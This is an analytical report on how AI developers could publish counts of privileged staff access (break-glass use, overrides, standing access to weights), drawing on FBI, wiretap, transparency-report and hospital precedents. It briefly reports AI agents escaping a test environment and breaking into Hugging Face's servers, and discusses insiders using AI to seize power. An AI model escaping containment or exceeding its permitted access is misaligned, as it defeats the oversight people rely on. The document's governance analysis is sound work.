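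The inspectors began with the agents' files and looked for each letter in the database, which tested whether the database was complete. Looking up each database entry in the files would have tested only accuracy, and every entry could have been correct even if letters were missing. Agents kept the files to run their investigations, not to produce statistics, so when a clerk at headquarters failed to enter a letter, the copy in the field remained.

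Still, both sets of records belonged to the FBI, so the comparison would not have revealed a letter missing from both. The review also found that between 2003 and 2005 an FBI unit bypassed national security letters by sending three phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", in which it asked for records at once because of an emergency and often promised that a subpoena would follow. In many cases the inspectors found no sign that anyone had asked for the subpoena, and sometimes there was no emergency. Even a perfect count of national security letters would have left out these requests, which were the FBI's equivalent of break-glass access without the review afterwards.

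### The wiretap mismatch

American judges and prosecutors must report wiretap orders in criminal cases to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which publishes yearly totals. For a long time, nobody outside government could check these totals. Then phone companies began to publish their own transparency reports.

Albert Gidari, a lawyer who had represented phone and internet companies in surveillance matters, compared the two sets of figures in *Wiretap Numbers Don't Add Up* (2015). The courts' total for 2014 was 3,554 wiretaps. AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile together reported 10,712, about three times as many.

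Differences in counting may explain some of the gap. If a suspect has phones with two companies, one court order can appear in both companies' figures, and a company may count an extension as a new order. Gidari did not think such differences were enough to explain a threefold gap. If he was right, prosecutors or judges were failing to report a large number of wiretaps. Checking this would require matching individual orders rather than comparing totals, but many of the orders are under seal. Cryptographers have since tried to get around that difficulty.

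Gidari's comparison is weaker evidence than the inspectors' review, which identified particular letters missing from a database. But any reader could have made it without official powers, because it used two public reports by organisations that had counted roughly the same thing without consulting each other.

### Whether an AI developer has a second record-holder

The FBI needs a phone company's help to obtain a suspect's phone records or listen to his calls, and the company then has a record of the demand. The FBI can search Section 702 data without involving anyone else, because the government already holds the messages. This helps explain why outsiders could challenge the wiretap statistics but had nothing to compare with the FBI's count of searches, and why the filter ran for ten years before the Justice Department's lawyers noticed it.

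Most privileged access at an AI developer resembles the searches because it involves only the company's own systems, as when an engineer reads the weights or a researcher runs a helpful-only model. Developers already report requests for user data, and those figures are easier to check than the proposed ones would be, because a government is the other party to each request. The proposed figures would cover access by the company's own staff.

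Cloud companies may also hold part of the record. Many developers rent computers from them, and their logs might show that someone moved a very large file out of storage or logged in with an emergency account. In the March example, where an administrator copied weights from a machine without a log, the cloud company might have recorded the traffic. But it could not easily tell a helpful-only model from the released version, and it would not know about an executive's order to override a block. It also may not be independent, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so much of its work has no outside host.

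Customers who receive records of staff access to their own data are in a position more like the phone companies'. If enough of them published these records, someone could add up the entries and compare the sum with the developer's total for that kind of access.

An override may also leave a trace in messages, because the person who set the block or refused the request may have kept the ones in which a superior overruled her. Like the FBI's case files, these messages are inside the organisation but exist for reasons unrelated to the published count. An inspector with permission to read them could start from the refusals and check whether the log records the overrides. An executive who set aside an automatic safeguard by himself might leave no such messages.

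None of these record-holders has to count what it sees, and a cloud company's contract may forbid it from publishing anything about a client. Gidari could make his comparison only because the phone companies regularly published totals in a unit close to the one the courts used. A developer that wanted outsiders to check its figures could ask its cloud host to publish its own total, such as the number of logins to emergency accounts, using a definition both companies had agreed on in advance. For access that leaves no trace with the host, the developer would have to let someone open its files, as the inspectors did in 2007, or watch its staff at work, as the Justice Department's lawyers did when they came across the filter.

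## How a published number can restrain an insider, and when it cannot

Even an accurate and complete count gives an insider a reason to behave differently only if someone outside the company reads it and responds in a way the insider would rather avoid.

### From a figure to a change of conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen policies that require organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as nutrition labels and school report cards. They found that such policies often fail or backfire. Their explanation uses what they call the action cycle, which Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had set out in an earlier paper. For a count of privileged access, the cycle comes down to four links:

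1. Someone reads the figure.
2. The reader understands it well enough to see a problem.
3. The reader can do something about it that the company or the insider cares about.
4. The company or the insider expects this and changes course.

Fung and colleagues cite Los Angeles restaurant grades as a case where disclosure worked at every step. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, know what it means, and can eat elsewhere. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

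Reporting of medical errors in American hospitals worked badly. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication takes expert judgement, and most patients ignore the figures and ask their doctor instead. Errors also tend to happen when few people are present, so it is hard to make hospitals report them honestly. Privileged access is closer to the hospital case than the restaurant case, because its uses are hard to judge and the engineer may be alone when using it.

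A published number can restrain a company even if few people read it, as long as those readers have some power over the company. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending, broken down by neighbourhood and by borrowers' race, gender and income. Advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators also considered the data when a bank applied for a merger, which gave banks a strong reason to listen to the groups. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective.

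Readers can also misunderstand a figure. When American factories had to publish how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, journalists treated the weight as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to reduce the total weight rather than the most harmful chemicals. A journalist could rank AI developers by their number of overrides, and the company with the most thorough logging might look the worst.

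The third link is the weakest for a private company. Employers had to label hazardous substances at work, but this had little effect, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little say over conditions. Most people who dislike an AI developer's figures are in a similar position. A legislator can do more. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. METR published its investigation in late August, and two weeks later a letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited it and challenged OpenAI over reports that it had given outside auditors data on only one week of the operation. But the senator was responding to a detailed account of one incident, and a quarterly total would have given him much less to ask about.

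Companies sometimes change their behavior before the public has seen any data. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products before nutrition labels became compulsory. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Fung and colleagues suggest that the prospect of publication can also help safety or finance officers who have argued for reforms without success, because they can win support by pointing to the damage a bad figure would do. A security engineer who wants to abolish standing access to the weights could use the same argument.

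A company may respond to a published number in a way that defeats the purpose of reporting it. Some factories may have replaced listed chemicals with unlisted ones that were more toxic, and others changed only their estimating methods. An AI company could similarly reduce its reported overrides by writing the exceptions into its policy, so that the same decisions no longer count as overrides.

### What voluntary reports have changed

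The policies in these studies were legal requirements, but publishing a count of privileged access would be voluntary for now. The closest evidence on voluntary counts comes from phone and internet companies that report government demands for customer data.

Parsons (2017), in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, applied the action cycle to these reports and concluded that they had led to some changes in corporate behaviour and more interest from outsiders, but had done little to make governments more accountable. According to the abstract reproduced in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017), some of the corporate change consisted of companies putting more information in their reports. This improvement in reporting is little evidence of how companies handle the data. Canadian companies also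 routinely left out how they helped with surveillance when the law did not require them to.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants developers to report on themselves, because a count of privileged access would consist entirely of the kind of conduct these companies left out.

Later studies mostly assess the quality of the reports. Ballard and Parsons (2022), in *Mixed traditions*, compared reports by thirteen telecoms companies in Canada, Britain and the United States from 2013 to 2020. Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica met all their criteria for detail, which included the number of customers affected. Shaw, a Canadian company, reported some requests in ranges of 0–100, so readers could learn little from them. Ballard and Parsons also observe that outsiders struggle to find out how companies produce unregulated reports. Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency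 reports?*, compared online platforms and found that none fully complied with the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards for reporting on content moderation.

A company may have good reasons to publish even if doing so does not change how its staff behave. Furl, in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, summarises research that treats these reports as a form of corporate social responsibility reporting, which generally gives companies legitimacy. This research does not show whether staff abused their access less after a company began to publish counts. To find out, researchers would need reliable figures from before publication, which companies rarely have a reason to release.

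### When the threat of exposure deters

A simple model helps to show which insiders might respond. Let *G* be what an insider gains from an abuse and *L* what he would lose through punishment. Let *p* be the chance that publication exposes him, and *s* the chance that sanctions still bite when the report appears. If he weighs only these things, publication deters him when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *G*.

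Suppose *G* = 10, *L* = 100 and *p* = 0.5. If sanctions are certain to take effect (*s* = 1), the insider's expected loss is 50, five times his gain. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of taking effect (*s* = 0.1), his expected loss is 5, half his gain, so he benefits on average from the abuse. The break-even point is *s* = 0.2.

Publication helps only if it adds to the checks a company already has. Suppose an insider expects to gain more than 5 but less than 15 from misusing his access, and is certain to lose 100 if caught. If internal review catches him only 5% of the time, his expected loss is 5, so he goes ahead. If publication raises the chance of exposure to 15%, his expected loss becomes 15 and he stops. Publication won't affect an insider whom internal review already deters, or one who expects to gain 1,000.

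Repeated abuse gives readers more chances to notice it. Suppose an employee runs a helpful-only model for his own purposes every night. If each quarterly report has a one-in-five chance of exposing him, the chance that at least one of four will do so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reports are independent. If he started before the first report, readers will think his use is part of the normal level, and they may never see a change.

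A quarterly count is probably most useful for exposing a gradual loosening of rules. Suppose that executives override safeguards 3 times in one quarter, then 6, 11 and 19 times in the next three. Each decision may have looked reasonable to the people who made it, and perhaps nobody in the company had added them up. Publishing the counts would make the trend obvious, and the executives would still be in their jobs when readers asked about it.

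A published number does little to restrain an insider who needs only one quick act. If an administrator copies a model's weights on 2 January and the company takes a month to prepare its first-quarter figures, the copy enters the public count at the end of April. By then she may have sold it and left the country. More frequent reports would help with slower schemes, but even a weekly report would come too late to stop a theft that takes an afternoon.

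AI could make the delay matter more. Forethought expects that a sufficiently advanced system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At the lower rate, someone with exclusive use of such a system would get more than seven years of thinking from it between two quarterly reports. If he used that time to take control of the institutions that might punish him, *s* would fall to nearly zero.

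A chief executive who controls the report can lower *p* as well. He can narrow the definition of an override, approve the redactions, or stop publishing. The following values are made up, but they illustrate how differently the same report could affect three people:

| Insider | *p* | *s* | Expected loss if *L* = 100 | Deterred if *G* = 10? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Employee who misuses a model every night | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | Yes |
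| Administrator who steals the weights once | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | No |
| Executive who edits the report | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | No |

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that the leader could not act alone to remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. A public count could help a little if the law required it on fixed dates, because a missed report would itself be a warning. A missed voluntary report would be a weaker warning, since voluntary reporting can stop for many mundane reasons.

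### Employees who know the true number

The executive usually can't falsify the report alone, although the model has so far assumed that he can. Some employees witnessed the events being counted and can tell if the published figure is false. An engineer who knows of four overrides can tell that a published count of three is wrong without seeing the log, whereas if the company published nothing, she would have nothing to contradict. This works best for small counts, since her four cases wouldn't disprove a published total of 300.

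Deterrence depends heavily on how many people know a figure is false. Suppose that ten people know and each has a 5% chance of speaking up. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If *L* = 100 and exposure always leads to sanctions, the executive's expected loss is 40, so a gain of 10 would not tempt him. If fear cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 1%, the expected loss falls to 9.6, which is less than the gain. It falls to about the same level if the chance stays at 5% but only two people know. Forethought worries about this second possibility, because leaders who replace staff with obedient AI systems also remove potential whistleblowers.

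Publishing a false figure can also break the law. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Those frameworks have to cover the security of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. A false count of the people who had read those weights could therefore well violate the rule, though a false count of staff who had looked at customers' data probably would not.

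The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. That is a small sum for a leading developer, though the publicity might hurt more. The rule also exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it could also protect one that logs very little and accurately reports what it logged. The FBI's count of searches, for example, left out ten years of filter use without anyone having to lie.

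US securities law adds another risk for Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. Shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could sue over a false figure. To prove fraud, they would generally have to show that the company meant to deceive investors or was reckless, and that the falsehood was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that what counts as material depends on the reader and the decision being made. For example, an investor may not care whether there were three overrides or four, but would care a lot about a figure that concealed the theft of the company's best model.

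In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, partly over how its website described its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the fraud claim about the website proceed, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company misdescribed its access controls. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025. The ruling suggests that a statement about staff access can support a fraud claim even when it appears outside a company's financial filings, but the SEC's withdrawal suggests that executives need not expect a regulator to pursue such a claim to the end.

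These laws depend on someone revealing the falsehood, so whoever does needs protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The engineer who maintains the access logs may not be in this group, but California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report lawbreaking to the government. At listed companies, the federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects staff who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

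None of these protections covers telling a newspaper. Their lists of recipients also leave out outside evaluators such as METR, even though an evaluator may be the outsider best able to understand what an employee has seen.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

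In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs mandated, and deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They say that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. In a post that Forlini quotes, Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.

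Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but they did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If this account is right, she reported her own use of standing access that she had already tried to give up. An employee who expects to be dismissed for such a report has a reason to keep quiet, and if employees keep quiet, the company's count will be too low.

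OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said it had not abandoned its safety commitments. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and it may have reasons not to publish the evidence against them. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

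Deterrence depends heavily on what the remaining staff believe. Korbak and colleagues say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff who aren't given specific reasons have to guess what is safe. Employees who could expose a false count would then be less likely to try. The letter asks for clear written rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, which would remove some of the guesswork and place little burden on the company.

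### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI's troubles with Grok put the action cycle to a test of sorts, although what the company published was the text of the chatbot's instructions rather than a count. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes how, in February, users of X discovered the instruction that protected Musk and Trump. They had asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without understanding the company's culture, and said that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

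The public was just as quick in May, when Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and cartoons. Many users posted screenshots on 14 May. CNBC Africa reports that CNBC got the same kind of answer from several accounts, and that xAI responded the next evening. The company published Grok's instructions and promised tighter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring of the chatbot's answers.

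All four links held in these two cases, at least far enough to make the company respond. Users saw the fault themselves and needed no expertise to know that a question about baseball should not produce an answer about genocide. Their complaints embarrassed xAI while the problem was ongoing. A quarterly count would have shown the May change several weeks later, as one additional event.

Publishing the instructions did less to restrain xAI. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone could read the line, and The Verge published an article about it on 7 July, which Czopek cites. But neither the journalist nor her readers could make xAI remove it. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments.

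xAI later put the blame elsewhere. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update late on 7 July brought back a set of obsolete instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. They were live for 16 hours. If this explanation is correct, someone reading the published instructions over the weekend would have been looking at the wrong text, because the harmful lines entered through another part of the system. It was again Grok's public answers that gave the problem away.

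The July line also differed from the earlier changes in that xAI seems to have wanted it. Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul a chatbot he considered too deferential to the mainstream media, and he announced the improved version himself. Publication can deter an employee from changing the instructions without permission, because he does not want his employer to find out. A chief executive who is happy for everyone to see his change loses nothing from publication, so his *L* is close to zero until something goes wrong.

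## Choosing what to count and reading the result

Readers could judge Grok's published instructions directly, but they learn much less from a count, because the same events can produce very different totals under different definitions. A developer therefore has to define what it is counting before it collects any figures, and publish those definitions with the results.

### Fix the unit

Suppose a storage system fails one night and an engineer uses break-glass access to repair it. Her emergency permission lasts two hours at a time, so she requests it five times. Her connection keeps dropping, and she logs in 14 times before morning. Her repair script opens 3,000 files, each a customer's stored conversation.

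| Unit | Count for that night | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|
| Person | 1 | Stays the same whether she opened one file or all of them |
| Request | 5 | Depends on how long each permission lasts |
| Session | 14 | Rises when the connection is unreliable |
| Item reached | 3,000 | One script can swamp everything else in the quarter |

All four figures are correct, so a company could publish "1" and a critic could publish "3,000" without either of them lying.

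The session is probably the best main unit to count. The system can record its start and end automatically, and a reviewer can examine it as a whole. It needs a time limit, because otherwise an engineer who never logs out would have only one session a quarter. A company could count a new session every 12 hours.

The other units are still useful as supporting figures. The number of items matters for customer data, since opening 3,000 conversations is a much larger intrusion than opening one. The count means little for model weights, which a company may store as one file or a thousand. The company should also group sessions with the same cause into incidents. Grouping them takes some judgement, but readers need the number of incidents to tell a trend from chance.

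An override is a decision rather than a session, so each order to set something aside counts once. Practice drills belong on a separate line, because otherwise a company that rehearsed its emergency procedures would look worse than one that never did.

### Choose the categories

Eight categories cover most of what an outsider would want to know:

1. People with standing access, by role: executives, researchers, infrastructure staff and contractors
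2. Requests for temporary access, granted and refused
3. Break-glass events
4. Overrides of a safeguard
5. Overrides of a reviewer's refusal
6. Privileged sessions by AI agents acting under a person's authority
7. The share of break-glass events and overrides that someone reviewed within a set time, and the share that someone independent reviewed
8. The reviewers' findings, and any sanctions

For standing access, the company should report the highest number of holders on any day of the quarter. If it reported the number on the last day, it could withdraw permissions on 30 June and restore them on 1 July. An average has a similar weakness if it covers too short a period. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the share of internal computing that goes to their internal models, averaged over the month before publication. A company could make that figure look better by changing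 how it uses computing for just that month.

Companies should report AI agents' sessions on a separate line. An engineer can hand a task to agents that use her credentials, and they may open thousands of sessions in an afternoon. Adding these to the human sessions would make changes in human access hard to see. But if the company left them out, anyone who wanted to avoid the count could have an agent do the job. The company should also report how many people authorised the agents, next to the number of sessions. Charnock and colleagues also ask how long internal models usually run without human steering, from seconds to days. This matters because an engineer whose agents have run for several days may have no idea what they have opened.

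"Independent" also needs a definition. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. This suggests a workable test: the reviewer must not answer to the person who used or approved the access.

The company's findings need a category for events that nobody could explain. Australia's My Health Record, a national system of online health summaries, shows why. Patients can restrict who sees their records, but health workers can override the restriction in an emergency. The agency that runs the system asks for a written explanation of each override. In 2019 the Australian National Audit Office found that some health providers had not replied, and that some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law. The agency had not reported any of these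 cases to the privacy regulator. If it had published findings only as "justified" or "misuse", the cases without a reply would have fit neither category.

The figures should come from automatic logs, because people are bad at reporting their own emergency access. In *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024), Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had all used the emergency override in 2022, according to the system's logs. Of the 222 that answered the question about their use, 145 said they had not used it, and only 37 gave the right number. Few seem to have been hiding their use. Fewer than 13% of the organisations reviewed their access logs, so most had no way of knowing about it.

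### Choose the denominators

A count of overrides means little until readers know how many chances there were for one. Five overrides of a safeguard that blocked something 500 times suggest that staff usually accept its decisions. If it blocked something only five times, staff ignored it every time. Each count therefore needs its own denominator:

- for break-glass sessions, all privileged sessions by people
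- for overrides of a safeguard, the number of times it blocked something
- for overrides of a reviewer, the number of refusals
- for reviews, every event that was due for review, including those that nobody looked at

Australian health workers used the emergency override 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019. Between those dates the government started giving people a record unless they opted out, and nine in ten Australians ended up with one. ANAO puts the March figure at about 0.1% of all access to the system but gives no percentage for July. The increase is too large to be chance, but without the July percentage readers can't tell whether health workers became more willing to use the override or the system became busier.

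Standing access is an exception, because the number of people who have it matters more than the percentage. If a company doubles its workforce and also doubles the number of people who can read the weights, the percentage stays the same, but twice as many people could steal the weights.

If a company worries that its total number of sessions would reveal how fast its research is moving, it could round the total. Rounding 4,769 sessions to 4,800 barely changes any rate that uses the total as its denominator. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest publishing summary figures where exact data on computing would reveal strategy.

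### A model report

The report below is for an imaginary developer with 2,000 staff. **All its figures are invented.** A session ends at logout or after 12 hours, and reviews are due within 14 days.

| Measure | April–June | July–September | Denominator, July–September |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Standing access: executives | 2 | 2 | |
| Standing access: researchers | 9 | 9 | |
| Standing access: infrastructure staff | 18 | 21 | |
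| Standing access: contractors | 0 | 0 | |
| Temporary access granted | 581 | 602 | 640 requests |
| Temporary access refused | 29 | 38 | 640 requests |
| Break-glass incidents | 2 | 6 | |
| Break-glass sessions | 9 | 31 | 4,800 privileged sessions by people |
| Overrides of a safeguard | 4 | 5 | 160 blocks |
| Overrides of a reviewer | 1 | 3 | 38 refusals |
| Privileged sessions by AI agents | 38,000 | 52,000 | 45 people authorised them |
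| Reviewed within 14 days | 14 (100%) | 36 (92%) | 39 break-glass sessions and overrides |
| Reviewed by someone independent | 12 (86%) | 30 (77%) | 39 break-glass sessions and overrides |
| Finding: justified | 13 | 33 | 39 break-glass sessions and overrides |
| Finding: broke procedure | 1 | 3 | 39 break-glass sessions and overrides |
| Finding: misuse | 0 | 0 | 39 break-glass sessions and overrides |
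| Unexplained or still open | 0 | 3 | 39 break-glass sessions and overrides |
| Misuse in a random sample of other sessions | 0 | 0 | 200 sessions |
| Sanctions | 0 | 1 | |
| Changes of definition | None | None | |

A reader can check some of this without seeing the log, because the granted and refused requests add up to 640 and the four kinds of finding add up to 39. A real company might have to withhold some of the smallest numbers, such as the single sanction, to avoid identifying someone.

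The fall in independent review from 86% to 77% is probably the most worrying change. The tripling of break-glass incidents may be due to chance, even though it is more striking.

### How a low count can mislead

A developer can report few break-glass events because many of its staff already have standing access. For example, suppose 300 people at developer A have standing access to the weights and only 6 people at developer B do. If A reports 12 break-glass events in a quarter and B reports 400, A will look far more disciplined to readers who see only those counts.

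A's 300 people never need break-glass access to open the weights, so the count leaves out everything they do. If each of them opens the weights 100 times in the quarter, nobody has to give a reason for any of those 30,000 sessions. At the same rate, B's six people would have 600 such sessions. Most other staff at B have to use break-glass access, which leaves a record for someone to review.

Dividing break-glass events by the number of people with standing access makes the comparison worse. The result is 0.04 for A and 67 for B. But people with standing access are the ones who least need break-glass access, so this ratio makes B look worse for having so few of them.

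That doesn't make B well run. Its staff declare more than four emergencies a day, so they are probably using break-glass access for ordinary work, and a reviewer who sees that many may stop reading them carefully. Still, A shouldn't be able to defend itself by citing B's figure. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may point to competitors with weaker governance to argue that their own is good enough. If developers publish only counts, A could make this argument about B even though B's controls may be stronger.

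Publishing only the emergency count also gives B an incentive to expand standing access. Suppose that 30 engineers account for 380 of its 400 events. If B gives them standing access, its next report will show about 20 emergency events, but 36 people will be able to open the weights without giving a reason. Barrett and colleagues' remedy for repeated emergency access, a safer tool for the task, would also lower the count. Readers can tell which change lowered it only if the report also gives the number of people with standing access.

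A company can also bring a count to zero by abolishing the category being counted. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, mentions that Oslo University Hospital chose not to use the emergency access function in the record system it was about to adopt. The hospital's count of emergency access in that system would be zero no matter which records its staff read.

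Counting can also deter people from using access they should use. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would trace it to them. In another survey, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the log had stopped them in this way. An engineer at an AI developer might let an outage continue while she looks for someone to approve her login. The company can reduce the problem by setting no target for the number of emergencies and punishing only misuse.

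### Emergency access in hospitals

No AI developer has published enough figures to show how many emergencies are normal. Hospitals have much more experience with emergency access. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that medical care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians need a way to bypass them.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such bypasses. It found the bypasses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and the reasons staff gave were so uninformative.

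Hystad relays figures from Røstad's thesis for eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. Staff could bypass the normal rules by choosing a reason from a list for everyday needs, or by using a separate function in emergencies. They used the everyday exception 54,096 times and the emergency function 67 times.

Hystad gives these as 17% and 0.07% of all look-ups, but the two percentages can't have the same denominator. If 54,096 is 17%, the total is about 318,000, and if 67 is 0.07%, it is about 96,000. Probably one is a share of look-ups and the other a share of patients' records. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites what seems to be the same research and reports that 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records through exceptions. The same month's activity can therefore be reported as 17%,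 about half or 45%, depending on the unit.

Hystad also obtained newer figures from Sørlandet Hospital, a trust with about 6,600 users of its record system. In August and September 2013, these users made 33,577 exceptions, of which only 180 were emergencies. The most common reason, with 10,031 uses, was internal control and quality assurance. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each and senior doctors fewer than 8. The normal permissions probably did not match the work people had to do, since medical crises can't explain this pattern.

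The trust had switched the previous autumn to a system that grants access according to decisions about a patient's care, not just the employee's role. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, an earlier Norwegian thesis that simulated both approaches, predicted that such a switch would make the number of exceptions more manageable. Hystad has no figures from before the switch, so it may have reduced the number, but more than 16,000 exceptions a month is still too many to review one by one.

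In Australia, uses of the emergency function made up a small share of all access, but health workers seldom used it for its purpose. According to ANAO, only 8.2% of uses involved a record on which the patient had set extra restrictions, and in the rest there was no such restriction to override. According to the OAIC, by 2022 health workers were using the function 6,557 times a year.

An AI developer should need fewer exceptions than a hospital. Hystad, citing Røstad, notes that most safety-critical systems deny access in doubtful cases, while hospitals allow it because a delay could harm a patient. A researcher who waits an hour for a helpful-only model loses only an hour of work. The hospital totals are therefore a poor forecast for AI companies, but they show how a bypass can become routine when ordinary permissions fit the work badly.

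Reviewers of a large log need a way to choose what to read. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week. The paper proposes that software find a reason for as many of these accesses as possible so that people can examine the rest. A developer could match break-glass sessions to outage reports in the same way. However, an insider who can file an outage report could use it to explain his own session, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the matched sessions.

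### Judging a rise from one quarter to the next

In the model report, break-glass incidents rose from 2 to 6. To see how surprising that is, we can assume that nothing changed between the quarters, so each of the eight incidents was equally likely to fall in either one.

Eight coins can land in 2⁸ = 256 ways. In 28 of them exactly six incidents fall in the later quarter, in 8 of them seven do, and in 1 all eight do. The chance of a rise at least this lopsided is therefore

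(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 37 / 256 ≈ 14%.

So a company where nothing had changed would still produce a split like this about one time in seven. The same proportional rise is much stronger evidence when the numbers are larger. If incidents rose from 20 to 60, the chance would be about 1 in 230,000.

Three things can spoil this calculation:

- *The events may not be independent.* Break-glass sessions rose from 9 to 31, which would have a chance of about 1 in 3,000 if each session were a separate coin. But one bad outage can produce a dozen sessions, so the calculation should use incidents.
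- *The opportunities may have changed.* If the company had twice as much privileged work in the second quarter, each incident had a two-thirds chance of falling in it. The chance of six or more out of eight is then about 47%.
- *The reader may have picked the most alarming line.* In a report with eight independent categories, each with eight events over two quarters, the chance that at least one shows such a rise is about 71%.

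A rise from two incidents to six is weak evidence that the rate changed, but readers might see the same rise if the rate had really tripled. They should ask what the six incidents were and wait for the next quarter's figure before concluding that controls have loosened.

### Judging a clean review

The reviewers in the model report also checked 200 other sessions, chosen at random, and found no misuse. It would be natural to conclude that there was none. But suppose that 1.5% of all sessions were misuse. Each session in the sample then had a 98.5% chance of being innocent, and the chance that all 200 were innocent is

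0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

When a sample of *n* sessions contains no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence (the rule of three). A clean sample of 200 therefore leaves a rate of up to about 1.5% possible. The company had 4,769 privileged sessions apart from the break-glass ones, so up to about 70 of them could have been misuse. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 sessions and find no misuse.

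The rule assumes that reviewers recognise all the misuse in the sessions they review. If they catch only half of it, the limit doubles to about 3%. The rule also assumes that the sessions are chosen at random. If managers choose which sessions to send for review, a clean result is almost no evidence about the others. Sampling the log also can't detect events that are missing from it.

A hospital trial suggests that detection can miss many cases of improper access. Hystad recounts that pattern-recognition software at Oslo University Hospital screened about 7.3 million look-ups of patient records. It gave 150 of them an especially high suspicion score, and managers followed up 29. Yet in two surveys of health workers, between 13.6% and 17.6% admitted to having read confidential information without a professional reason. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys counted people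 rather than look-ups, but Hystad thought the software had found surprisingly few cases.

### Changing a definition

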